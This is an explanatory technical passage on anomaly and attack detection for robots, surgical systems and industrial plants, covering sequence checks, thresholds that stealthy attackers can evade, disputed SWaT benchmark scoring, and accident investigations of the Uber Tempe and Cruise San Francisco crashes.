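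This kind of model, called a Markov chain, takes only the current step into account. It would accept a tenth part in a tray with nine places, because the transition from "arrive" to "release" is always normal. *Insight in Cyber Safety when Remotely Operating*, a student report, describes a similar limit for event logs from the Velsertunnel in the Netherlands. A Markov chain easily detected illegal sequences of events but had more difficulty detecting legal sequences that might still be anomalous.

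### Rules with a margin

Temporal logic is a formal notation for rules about time, with terms such as "always", "until" and "within 2.5 seconds". In the example, the gripper must stay closed until the tool is within 5 millimetres of the tray position. A simple check of this rule gives only a yes or a no. Some versions of temporal logic also give a margin, which is positive if the robot kept the rule and negative if it broke it. For each release, it is

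margin = 5 mm − distance from the tray position

A release 2 millimetres from the target has a margin of 3, and one 200 millimetres away has a margin of −195. If a rule must always hold, its overall margin is the smallest one during the run. If something has to happen at least once within a time limit, the overall margin is the largest one within that time.

When two conditions must both hold, the engineer puts their margins on a common scale and takes the smaller one as the combined margin. Suppose the tool must also be no more than 20 millimetres above the tray. If it is 2 millimetres off to the side and 15 millimetres up, the margins are 3 and 5 millimetres. Dividing them by their tolerances of 5 and 20 millimetres gives 0.6 and 0.25, so the combined margin is 0.25.

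A shrinking margin can reveal a problem before the robot breaks a rule. If the arm releases parts 1 millimetre from the target in January and 4 millimetres away in March, every cycle passes the check, but the margin falls from 4 millimetres to 1. An engineer could feed this margin into the cumulative-sum test to detect the drift.

Either a person writes the rules or a program finds them. *Detecting Process-Aware Attacks in Sequential Control Systems* presents a method that automatically infers temporal safety rules for a plant's sensors and actuators and then monitors them.

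### Checks of preconditions and effects

A robot can also carry out the right steps in the right order on the wrong object. *ConditionNET* (Sliwowski and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a robot that should pick up apple juice but picks up orange juice instead. The gripper closes and measures a force, so its sensors indicate success.

ConditionNET is a neural network that takes a camera image and a text description of the current action. It classifies the image as showing the action's precondition, its effect or neither. For "release the part into the tray", the precondition is the gripper holding the part over the tray, the effect is the part lying in the tray, and a part on the floor is neither.

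The program that runs the task supplies the expected answer. The image should show an action's precondition while the robot prepares for it and the action's effect afterward. The monitor raises an alarm if the network's answer differs from the expected one for eight consecutive images. Sliwowski and Lee added this rule because of false alarms.

The monitor suspends its checks during the main part of an action, such as pouring, because the image can be ambiguous then. In one demonstration, a person pulled the arm while it was pouring and caused a spill. The network's output changed at once, but the monitor raised the alarm only when the pouring phase ended. The robot could then start its recovery, but the alarm was too late to prevent the spill.

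Sliwowski and Lee trained and tested the network on 235 existing recordings of a Baxter robot and 544 new ones of a Franka arm picking up, pouring, placing and wiping. The action failed in 138 of the new recordings. They used 70% of each set for training and the rest for testing. The table compares ConditionNET with three of the other methods they tested.

| Method | F1, Baxter | F1, Franka |
|---|---|---|
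| General model that answers questions about images | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| FinoNET, which does not receive the action | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Ready-made image and text features with a small classifier | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| ConditionNET | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The general model could answer questions about how objects were arranged, but it often failed on questions about whether the robot was holding one. Sliwowski and Lee attribute these failures to the lack of robots in the model's training images.

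Giving the network the current action as input made the largest difference. Without the part that receives this input, the F1 score on the combined recordings fell from 0.96 to 0.63. This version also lacked an additional training objective, but removing that objective alone lowered the score by only 0.03. The same image can be normal in one step and wrong in another, so errors are much harder to detect without information about the current step.

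The results probably overstate how well the network would work elsewhere, because Sliwowski and Lee report that it generalised poorly to robots not in its training data. It also needs to be told the current action. A task program can supply this, but a learned policy that outputs only movements cannot, because it has no named steps. The score for disagreement between action chunks, described earlier, does not need named steps.

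### Why long sequences cause more false alarms

The chance of a false alarm during a task grows with the number of steps, as it does with the number of sensor readings. With 20 actions and a false-alarm rate of 5% per action, 64% of normal runs would contain at least one false alarm.

Wenger and colleagues had this problem with a swarm of robots that spread out to watch over an area, each reporting its position every three seconds. The likelihood score described earlier takes into account the area's outline and the other robots' positions. It scores movements rather than named steps, but the statistics are the same. Flagging a robot after a single unlikely move caught most misbehaving robots but also flagged too many normal ones.

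One remedy is to count the unlikely moves. If each normal move has a probability f of counting as unlikely, the probability of exactly k unlikely moves among n is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · fᵏ · (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With n = 20 and f = 5%, a normal robot makes one unlikely move on average. The probability of three or more is 7.5%, and of four or more 1.6%. To keep false alarms below 5%, the monitor should raise an alarm only after four unlikely moves.

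Wenger and colleagues' rule raises an alarm when P(k) is below the limit, whereas a proper test adds up the probabilities of k or more unlikely moves. For 20 moves, both require four unlikely moves to raise an alarm. But for 100 moves, the published rule would flag a robot that made no unlikely moves, because the probability of that is only 0.6%. The runs in the study had at most 50 moves, too few for this to happen with f = 5%.

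Counting also ignores how unlikely each move was. The other remedy is to average the moves' log-probabilities. Suppose that the log-probabilities of normal moves are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is −2.64 for a single move and −1.37 for the average of 20 moves.

| 20 moves | Unlikely moves (below −2.64) | Average | Count of four | Average below −1.37 |
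|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at −1.6 | 0 | −1.6 | No alarm | Alarm |
| One at −15, the rest at −1 | 1 | −1.7 | No alarm | Alarm |

The average catches both a robot that is always slightly off and one that makes a single extreme move. But if the robot in the second row continues normally, its average rises above the threshold again after about 40 moves. Wenger and colleagues observed this when the monitor flagged a misbehaving robot and later cleared it. A trip would avoid this because it holds until a reset.

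The rules were tested on 1,000 simulated runs for each type of misbehaviour and on 206 runs with real robots. In simulation, the averaging rule detected at least 80% of the misbehaving robots of each type and flagged fewer than 5% of the normal ones. The counting rule exceeded its 5% limit on false alarms, possibly because a robot's successive moves are not independent. It also tended to miss robots whose only sign of misbehaviour was a single large jump in position. These jumps were shorter in the real robots' smaller test area, and the averaging rule missed some of them too. Flagging a single unlikely move worked better there.

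A single early release is enough to make the arm drop a part. An average over the shift would hide that error, so a rule against early release has to act immediately. Counts and averages are better suited to errors that build up over many steps.

### Gestures in robotic surgery

Surgeons don't follow a fixed sequence, and a surgical robot has no list of steps when it carries out their hand movements. Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020), in *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, therefore trained a neural network to infer the current gesture, such as pushing the needle through tissue, from the robot's movements. A separate network for each gesture is trained to detect when the surgeon or robot performs it incorrectly. The monitor does not check whether the gestures come in the right order.

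One test, in which a gripper moved a block to a receptacle, closely resembles the tray example. Yasar and Alemzadeh recorded 20 normal runs in a simulator and altered the gripper's angle and position 651 times. The gripper dropped the block in 392 cases and failed to release it at the end in 106.

The effect of a fault depended on its timing. Holding the gripper at a small angle of 0.3 to 0.8 radians for 55% to 70% of the run led to an error in only 2 of 72 trials. Holding it there for 65% to 90% of the run led to an error in 94 of 96, probably because the fault extended into the step when the gripper should open. A fixed limit on the gripper's angle could not distinguish these cases.

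The other test used 39 recordings of surgeons of varying skill suturing on a laboratory version of the da Vinci surgical robot. The researchers watched the videos and marked 144 of the 793 gestures as errors. The table compares their monitor with a single network that had no information about the gesture.

| Task and monitor | AUROC | F1 | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing, no gesture | 0.71 | 0.72 | 221 ms before the error |
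| Suturing, with gesture | 0.81 | 0.76 | 57 ms after |
| Block transfer, no gesture | 0.74 | 0.73 | 457 ms after |
| Block transfer, with gesture | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1,693 ms after |

Using the gesture improved accuracy but delayed the alarm, because the monitor first had to recognise the gesture. An alarm 1.7 seconds after the error comes too late to keep the block from falling. The times varied widely, with standard deviations of about one second for suturing and five seconds for block transfer, so the averages are a poor guide to the timing of any single alarm.

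Some of the early alarms may also have been early only by chance, because the alarm time is that of the first flagged sample in a gesture, and the best suturing monitor flagged about 27% of safe samples even when the researchers supplied the correct gesture. A robot that stopped at every flagged sample would be unusable in an operating theatre.

The researchers also defined errors broadly, counting a second attempt to position the needle as an error. The monitor's F1 score was only 0.33 for needle positioning, compared with 0.90 for pulling the suture through, where a common error was that an instrument left the camera's view. An earlier study, *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019), raised the question of how to alert a surgical team safely. Its tests covered one task and a small number of trials with non-experts.

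### Command sequences in industrial plants

In a plant, a central computer sends commands to many controllers, and commands that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. Caselli, Zambon and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling Message Sequences for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, give the example of a steam pipe. The commands to fully open the inlet valve and to close the outlet valve are each permitted, but together they drive the pressure to its maximum. An attacker could send them deliberately, or an operator could send them by mistake.

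Caselli and colleagues built Markov chains from one to five days of normal traffic at a water treatment plant, a gas storage site and a gas distribution network. The recordings show how often a detector might raise false alarms, although they did not build one in this study.

At the water plant, each connection between the central computer and a controller carried about 10 million events in five days. Every event was one of 21 or 22 kinds of request to read data. On one connection, 30 transitions accounted for 99.8% of the traffic. If a monitor permitted only these, the remaining 0.2% would cause about 20,000 false alarms, or one every 22 seconds. Permitting every transition in the recordings would prevent these alarms, but the monitor would accept roughly half of all possible transitions.

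The traffic was irregular, probably because the central computer ran several reading loops at once and their requests mixed in a random order. Earlier monitors were designed for traffic with a fixed cycle, and Caselli and colleagues concluded that one such design would have produced many false alarms on their data. *Timing Patterns and Correlations in Spontaneous SCADA Traffic* notes that other studies of working plants have also found traffic without a regular cycle.

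At the gas storage site, many rare transitions appeared to result from operators' actions. The model of the traffic between the central computer and the main controller had about 280 states and 1,280 transitions, some of which occurred only once. About half of the operator actions in the plant's log coincided with such rare transitions. These were most numerous in two periods, which matched the only two occasions when operators manually cancelled alarms and reset the system to normal. A monitor that flagged rare transitions would therefore have raised more alarms while operators were handling the existing ones.

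### Hand-written rules or learned order

An alarm from a hand-written rule can identify the error, for example that the gripper opened 200 millimetres before the tray, but an operator learns much less from a low sequence probability. In *Reading between the fields*, Yüksel, den Hartog and Etalle write that plants have seldom used anomaly detection against attacks partly because its alarms lack usable information and are often false.

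Hand-written rules cover only the cases their author thought of. The arm's five events form 25 possible pairs, so an engineer can decide on each one. The 280 states at the gas storage site form 78,400 pairs, too many to check by hand. Even a complete list of pairs would not keep the tenth part out of a full tray, because that requires a rule about the number of parts.

The cause of an error can also lie several steps back. Altan and Sariel (2020), in *What went wrong?*, describe a robot that stacks three blocks. It places the second block off-centre, and the tower collapses when the robot adds the third. Checking the steps against a list of permitted ones would reveal no error, because the robot placed the blocks in the right order. Checking the effect of each action could reveal the misplaced block before the robot added another, but only if someone had specified, or the network had learned,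 how well the blocks must line up.

A monitor that learns the order of actions from recorded runs can pick up a rule that nobody wrote down, but it also flags legitimate changes. If a new recipe adds a barcode scan between lifting and moving, the monitor could flag the new transition from "lift" to "scan" in every cycle, which at 120 cycles an hour means 120 false alarms an hour. An engineer can update a state machine by replacing the "lift" to "move" transition with two new ones, but a learned model needs new recorded runs. Until there are enough of them, the monitor is either off or unreliable.

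For a single arm, it therefore makes sense to write rules for the few steps that could do damage in the wrong order, and to let only those rules stop the machine. A learned model can run alongside them and report unusual sequences, which an engineer can permit or forbid. Caselli and colleagues similarly suggest filtering out sequences known to come from operators.

Maintenance needs its own list because a technician may have good reason to open the gripper halfway along its path. Switching the monitor off during the work, though simpler, would remove the check on an accidental release while someone is standing near the arm.

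## Attack tests on industrial-control testbeds and robots

An attacker may adapt to a monitor's threshold, unlike a fault such as a worn bearing. If the monitor trips at a residual of 5 newton-metres, an attacker who knows this can keep the disturbance at 4.9. An attacker can also falsify values without changing the order of the steps, so a monitor that checks only the sequence raises no alarm. Tests with staged faults can't show how well a monitor detects such attacks, because those faults stay the same whatever the threshold.

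### Checking readings against physics

Physics-based attack detection relies on a residual, as collision detection does. It predicts the next sensor reading from the last one and the current commands. For a water tank, the prediction is

next level = current level + (inflow − outflow) / base area

where the flows are volumes per time step. With a base of 1 square metre and an inflow of 1 litre per second, the level rises by 1 millimetre a second. If the sensor reports a rise of only 0.4 millimetres, the residual is 0.6 millimetres at every reading, and a threshold of 5 millimetres on single readings never trips. A cumulative-sum test with an allowance of 0.2 millimetres adds 0.4 each second and trips after 13 seconds.

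Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) reviewed the field in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* and found that most earlier detectors tested each reading separately.

### The largest deviation that goes undetected

Urbina and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who always stays below that threshold. The detection rate is then zero at every threshold, so neither it nor AUROC can distinguish a good monitor from a bad one. The researchers therefore calculated how far such an attacker could move a safety-relevant quantity per unit of time, and plotted this against the mean time between false alarms. The better of two monitors allows the smaller deviation for the same frequency of false alarms.

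In the tank example, a threshold of 5 millimetres on single readings limits the false part of the level to 5 millimetres per second, or 300 millimetres in a minute. The cumulative sum allows 5.2 millimetres in the first second and 0.2 in each later one, or 17 millimetres in a minute. (A fair comparison would first set both tests to the same false-alarm frequency, as Urbina and colleagues did.)

One test used SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working water plant in Singapore with six treatment stages. One stage doses the water with acid, and a pH below 5 damages the plant's membranes and pipes. In a first trial, a simple linear model with a cumulative-sum test detected every attack. But when the attacks adapted to the threshold, the pH fell below 5 in less than 3 minutes with a more detailed linear model, and in more than 5 minutes with the most detailed nonlinear model. The detection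 rate in the first trial did not measure how little time an operator would have to respond.

In another stage, the controller closes a tank's inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. To cause a spill, an attacker therefore has to make the reported level 0.3 metres too low. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks lasting 40 minutes on average. Testing single readings prevented a spill only when the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. The cumulative-sum test prevented a spill at a setting that produced one false alarm every 170 minutes.

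Urbina and colleagues consider that frequency tolerable, which is reasonable if an alarm only alerts an operator. If each alarm stopped the plant, it would stop needlessly about eight times a day. The estimate is rough because it is based on eight hours of normal operation, in which only about three such alarms would occur. The pH comparison covered only settings that produced a false alarm at least once every two minutes or so.

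The damage an attack can do depends on the controller as well as the monitor. In simulations of a power grid, Urbina and colleagues found it harder to hide false commands than false sensor readings, because the attacker has to predict how the grid will respond. A controller that keeps correcting until the error is gone eventually brought the grid back to its normal frequency, although the temporary deviation could still be large. In data from a US water utility with more than 100 controllers, a model of two closely related signals limited an attacker to smaller deviations than a model of one, provided that the attacker controlled only one of the two signals. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can keep the residual at zero, so no threshold will detect the attack.

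### Why benchmark scores on SWaT are disputed

Most researchers who use SWaT work with recordings. According to *SRLR* (2025), these cover seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks, with readings from 51 sensors and actuators. About 12% of the test readings were taken during attacks. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes the 41 attacks in the 2015 recordings as a realistic challenge, ranging from stealthy changes to aggressive ones. But recorded attacks, even stealthy ones, can't adapt to a new detector's threshold.

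The way detectors are scored has drawn more criticism than the attacks. Under a common rule called point adjustment, one alarm anywhere in an attack counts as detecting every reading in it. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 readings belong to a single attack, and a detector flags 1% of readings at random. It flags about 10 readings in the attack and 90 outside it, for an F1 score of 2%. After point adjustment, all 1,000 attack readings count as detected, and F1 rises to 96%.

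Point adjustment also raises the scores of real detectors. *SRLR* compares methods on attacks against a system that controls grid frequency. Point adjustment raised the F1 scores of two weaker detectors from 0.75 and 0.72 to 0.99, while the best detector stayed at 0.99, so a large difference almost disappeared. On SWaT, *RoCA* (2025) found that a simple baseline beat many neural networks under point adjustment and another lenient measure. *Position* (2024) calls on researchers to stop using SWaT as a benchmark because it is flawed, citing a personal communication from the data-mining researcher Eamonn Keogh.

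*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains that defenders of point adjustment consider a single alarm enough for an operator to examine the whole incident. This argument applies even more strongly to a monitor that stops the machine, since one alarm ends the run. But point adjustment gives the same credit to an alarm in the last second of an attack as to one in the first. The paper also describes a variant that counts an attack as detected only if the alarm comes within a set number of readings of the attack's start, which suits a stopping monitor much better. False alarms still need to be counted separately, per hour or per shift.

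Newer measures also have weaknesses. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested them with random scores on six other benchmarks. In a single run, random scores rarely came close to the best real detector under any of them. When Lyu kept the best of several random runs, some measures became unreliable after 3 runs and those based on the ROC curve after about 9 to 11. Measures based on precision and recall hardly changed. A researcher who tries many settings and reports only the best result could unintentionally inflate a score in the same way.

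SWaT is still widely used, and *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) treats it as an established benchmark. Some recent work scores detectors on it more strictly. *PhaseNet++* (2026) does not use point adjustment, and it sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from normal operation, without using the attack labels. That threshold would still flag about 1% of normal windows (short stretches of readings), or about 14 false alarms a day at one independent window a minute.

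### Thresholds that adapt

A single fixed threshold is also a problem for medical devices. *Hybrid Anomaly Detection in Time Series by Combining Kalman Filters* (Puder, Zink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a motorised operating table, which bends differently under each patient. The paper uses a physical model for the predictable part of the motion and a learned model for the rest.

The adaptive threshold of Aghaei Attar and colleagues, which did well on exoskeleton faults, also reached an F1 score of 92.7% on emulated attacks against a solar or battery inverter's network traffic. But neither test included an attacker who knew how the threshold adapts. Such an attacker could make changes slowly enough for the threshold to rise with the residual, which would hide the attack much as constant retraining hides wear. A fixed upper limit on the threshold, set from trusted recordings,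 would restrict this.

The recordings used to train a monitor may also contain attacks, and a monitor that learns to treat an attack as normal may never raise an alarm over it. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) examines detectors trained on such data and notes that rankings of detectors can change substantially with the measure and the test procedure.

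### Checking a surgical robot's commands in advance

RAVEN II is a research robot for remote-controlled surgery. *Targeted attacks on teleoperated surgical robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) showed that malicious commands could evade its safety checks and make its arms jump. The robot's software compared commands with fixed limits but didn't check them again just before they reached the motors.

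Their monitor adds a check at that last point. It predicts what each command would do, using a model of the motors and the three joints that position the instrument. If the predicted movement is too large, the monitor blocks the command and stops the robot. The prediction takes about 0.01 milliseconds of each 1-millisecond control cycle, so the check can finish before the arm moves. A residual calculated from sensor readings is available only after the movement has begun.

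Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* that such a monitor can't detect a false reading on the way back from the robot. They looked for the smallest deviation of the instrument tip that a monitor could detect, using 1 millimetre as the largest clinically acceptable error. A neural network examined joint positions and motor torques in windows of 227 milliseconds. The table shows the results for false position readings.

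| Form of the false reading | Smallest deviation with an AUROC of 0.9 | Smallest deviation under a fixed false-alarm limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden step | 0.14 mm | None found |
| Gradual change | 1.30 mm | None found |
| Added noise | 0.03 mm | None found |

A sudden step was detectable well below 1 millimetre, but the same deviation was much harder to detect when it built up gradually. False alarms are a bigger problem because the monitor makes 15,850 decisions an hour. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per decision would produce about 16 false alarms an hour, so the threshold has to be very high. At every false-alarm limit their data allowed them to test, Zhang and colleagues found that the monitor could not reliably detect any deviation in the range they tried. An AUROC of 0.9 is therefore far too low for a monitor that could stop an operation.

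No single hand-designed check covered every place an attacker might interfere. Comparing commanded and reported positions revealed false motor torques from 0.53 millimetres upward and false position commands from 2.85 millimetres. Comparing torque with reported movement revealed false position readings from 0.81 millimetres. These figures are also for an AUROC of 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues added the deviations to recordings of normal operation and, for false commands, used a model to estimate how the arm would respond. The tests therefore didn't show whether a stop would come in time. For gradual changes, the researchers estimate that a monitor would give at most tens of milliseconds of warning before the deviation became large. A surgeon couldn't react that quickly, but an automatic stop could use the warning.

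### A tolerance envelope around an industrial arm's path

An industrial arm that repeats one task has a programmed path, so a monitor can raise an alarm when the arm strays from that path by more than a set tolerance. If the tolerance is 2 millimetres, a weld 3 millimetres off the path raises an alarm. But this monitor doesn't detect an arm that follows the path too fast, even though the weld may be too weak.

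Avanzi, Longari and colleagues (2023), in *Task Aware Intrusion Detection for Industrial Robots*, compared an envelope detector by Narayanan and colleagues with their own predictive detector, which predicts each joint's angle from the preceding cycles. In simulation, both detected a 5-millimetre shift about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.93 for the envelope detector and 0.92 for the predictive detector. When the speed rose slowly, the envelope detector's score fell to 0.006 and the predictive detector's to 0.27.

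They also tested their detector on a real ABB arm that moved an object about half a metre. After 120 normal cycles, they shifted where the arm put the object down. The table counts whole cycles and excludes those used for training.

| Shift | Altered cycles detected, simulation | False alarms, simulation | Altered cycles detected, real arm | False alarms, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 4 of 4 | 0 of 115 | 2 of 4 | 15 of 114 |
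| 2 mm | 4 of 4 | 0 of 115 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 113 |
| 5 mm | 4 of 4 | 0 of 115 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 114 |

Detection was perfect in simulation, but the real arm's small variations hid shifts of 1 and 2 millimetres. Each test had only four altered cycles, so the detection rates for the real arm are very uncertain.

In the speed test, the arm started at 200 millimetres per second and sped up slightly every five cycles. The detector retrained itself on the latest five cycles, so it could have learned to treat the gradual increase as normal. It raised an alarm after 90 cycles, when the speed had risen by 1.8 millimetres per second, or 0.9%. Avanzi and colleagues think it detected the change because they had fixed the expected cycle length in advance, and the faster cycles no longer matched it. This supports keeping at least one trusted reference that the monitor does not update.

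### Alarms that an attacker wants to cause

An attacker may also want to trip the monitor, because anyone who can cause a false alarm can stop the machine. *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015) reports an earlier series of attack tests on RAVEN II and is an early source on abuse of the emergency stop. In the tests by Alemzadeh and colleagues, altered commands made the arm jump, and the robot's protection stopped it as designed. But malicious software that survives a restart could trigger the same stop after every restart, leaving the surgical team unable to use the robot.

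Since a trip holds until someone resets it, a brief disturbance can cause a long interruption. If inspection and restart take 20 minutes, three false alarms an hour would halt production completely. Operators may also bypass the monitor if it stops the machine too often, which would leave the machine unprotected against a later attack.

A lower threshold reduces the deviation that an attacker can hide, but it also makes a stop easier to cause. If the collision monitor is sensitive, an attacker may be able to stop the robot by knocking the arm lightly, without breaking into a computer. The thieves in Colledanchise's example likewise needed only boxes to divert a delivery robot. Raising the threshold helps against light knocks but not against falsified sensor readings, which can be as large as the attacker likes.

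### Separate sensors, isolated limits and staged responses

A separate sensor makes both kinds of attack harder if its signal doesn't pass through the same controller. Avanzi and colleagues recommend wiring the monitor directly to the joint sensors, since an attacker may control everything the robot's controller reports. In their experiments, they read the data from the controller's memory, so they didn't test this arrangement.

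Zhang and colleagues used recordings from external encoders on RAVEN II. Over six hours with a 500-gram load, one joint's reported position drifted 0.8 degrees from the external measurement, far too slowly for the 227-millisecond windows to detect. Cables stretch in normal use, so the drift alone doesn't prove tampering. To tell tampering from stretch, the researchers compared the drift with the positions of two other motors that share a cable path. An attacker who could also falsify those positions, and who knew their relationship to the drift to within about 10%, could make tampering look like stretch. A simple limit on the difference from the external encoder would still detect the drift, whatever its cause.

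An isolated safety channel, such as the certified monitors described earlier, keeps enforcing its fixed limits during an attack as long as other computers can't change its settings. In the tank example, a float switch at 1.0 metre that closes the inlet directly would prevent the spill whatever level reading the controller received. The switch wouldn't detect a wrong pH, so it can't replace the physics-based monitor. The channel also has to be isolated in practice, because attackers may otherwise reach it, as they reached a plant's safety controllers in the Triton case.

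Staged responses reduce what an attacker gains from a false alarm. Urbina and colleagues describe earlier work in which the controller responded to an alarm by ignoring the suspect sensor and estimating the process's state from its own commands. Those researchers checked that switching over on a false alarm would never make the process unsafe. The method works only while the estimate stays accurate.

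If a robot arm slows down on a first alarm and stops only when a separate sensor confirms the problem, a single false alarm slows production without stopping it. However, an attacker who suppresses the second sensor's alarm could prevent the stop, so a breach of a certified limit should stop the arm without confirmation.

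## Accident investigations: stops that came late, wrongly or not at all

Designers, as well as attackers, keep monitors from stopping machines. Designers usually do this to avoid false alarms, and accident investigators can often reconstruct from recorded data how that choice affected the outcome.

### Uber in Tempe: a one-second wait

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

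| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified her | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternately "other" and vehicle, not in the path | None |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, standing still, not in the path | None |
| 1.5 | 44 | "Other", partly in the path | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, fully in the path | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
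| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle, fully in the path | Alert to the operator, plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The car's speed fell from 45 to 39 mph (63 km/h) largely because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The software had detected the woman from about 107 metres away but never predicted that she would cross in front of the car. It did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and usually treated her as a new, stationary object. This was similar to resetting a cumulative sum just before it reaches its threshold. When her classification stayed the same for a moment, the software treated her as moving along the next lane.

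A correct prediction would have left enough time to stop with fairly gentle braking. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. Within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes. According to the NTSB's figures, the car was about 50 metres from her when the software first classified her as a bicycle.

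Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which only braking beyond these limits could prevent a collision. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it added this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on a 2024 recall of Cruise's driverless cars warns that unexpected braking may increase the risk of rear-end collisions.

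If the hazard remained after one second and the permitted braking could still prevent a collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it only sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even though hard braking would have made the collision less severe.

During the one-second wait, the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres. The slow build-up of braking mattered as well as the delay. A rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds suggests that immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to between 31 and 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber introduced after the crash, immediate braking would have reduced it to about 22 or 23 mph, with about a third of the kinetic energy of the actual impact.

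The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be reasonable in a system still under development, because false alarms are to be expected. It criticised combining this suppression with too few other safeguards and a rule against braking when that would only make a crash less severe.

### The safeguards behind Uber's software

Uber disabled Volvo's automatic emergency brake in autonomous mode because its own radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

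In these simulations, Volvo's brake activated 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected an emergency. It avoided the collisions by slowing the car enough for the pedestrian to move out of its path. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the simulations probably overstate its system's performance. However, the NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain, in which a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

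The operator, the other safeguard, looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, from six seconds before impact until about one second before. The software gave her no alert when it began suppressing the brakes, and the alert 0.2 seconds before impact came too late for her to prevent the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

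Uber relied on human attention when its software did not intervene, and inattention was foreseeable. In the autumn of 2017, it had cut the crew from two people to one. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, even though it checked the videos infrequently.

After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, allowed braking to build up four times as fast and let the car brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. It also kept Volvo's emergency brake switched on, after changing its own radar's frequency and setting rules for which system had priority. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, down from an earlier limit of 45 mph. A car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so its software can wait longer for better evidence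 before it brakes. The result therefore doesn't show how many false alarms the new rules would cause at 45 mph.

### Cruise in San Francisco: a stop that did not last

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco stopped after hitting a pedestrian, but then moved again and dragged her. The fullest technical account is a partly redacted analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, attached to an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Times in the table are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

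| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
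| 3.8 | The traction control system responds to a spinning wheel |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final standstill, about 6 metres further on |

The car's collision detector wrongly registered the impact as a side impact. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's response to a collision depended on factors such as the location of the impact, its apparent severity and the other road users involved. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was. Here it pulled over, but it would have made an emergency stop if the detector had registered a frontal impact.

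The software located the impact using the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was lying so close to the car that the car's body hid most of her from the laser scanners. They could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

A map error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the map labelled the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software looked for another place to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was despite the wrong classification.

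Pulling over can be safer than staying stopped in traffic, so an immediate stop isn't always the safe state. But after hitting a pedestrian, the car needed to locate her before it moved. It waited only 0.05 seconds, far too short for anyone to check. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. The staff connected while it was already pulling over.

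The car could end the stop at 1.78 seconds without a reset, so it was not a trip in the sense used for factory robots. Holding every stop after a collision would block more lanes, and Cruise had already clashed with San Francisco over congestion and obstructed emergency vehicles. A compromise would be to hold the stop only when the car may have hit a person and can't establish where that person is. This rule would have applied here, because the software treated anything the car hit other than a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, even when it could not identify the object.

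### What ended the dragging

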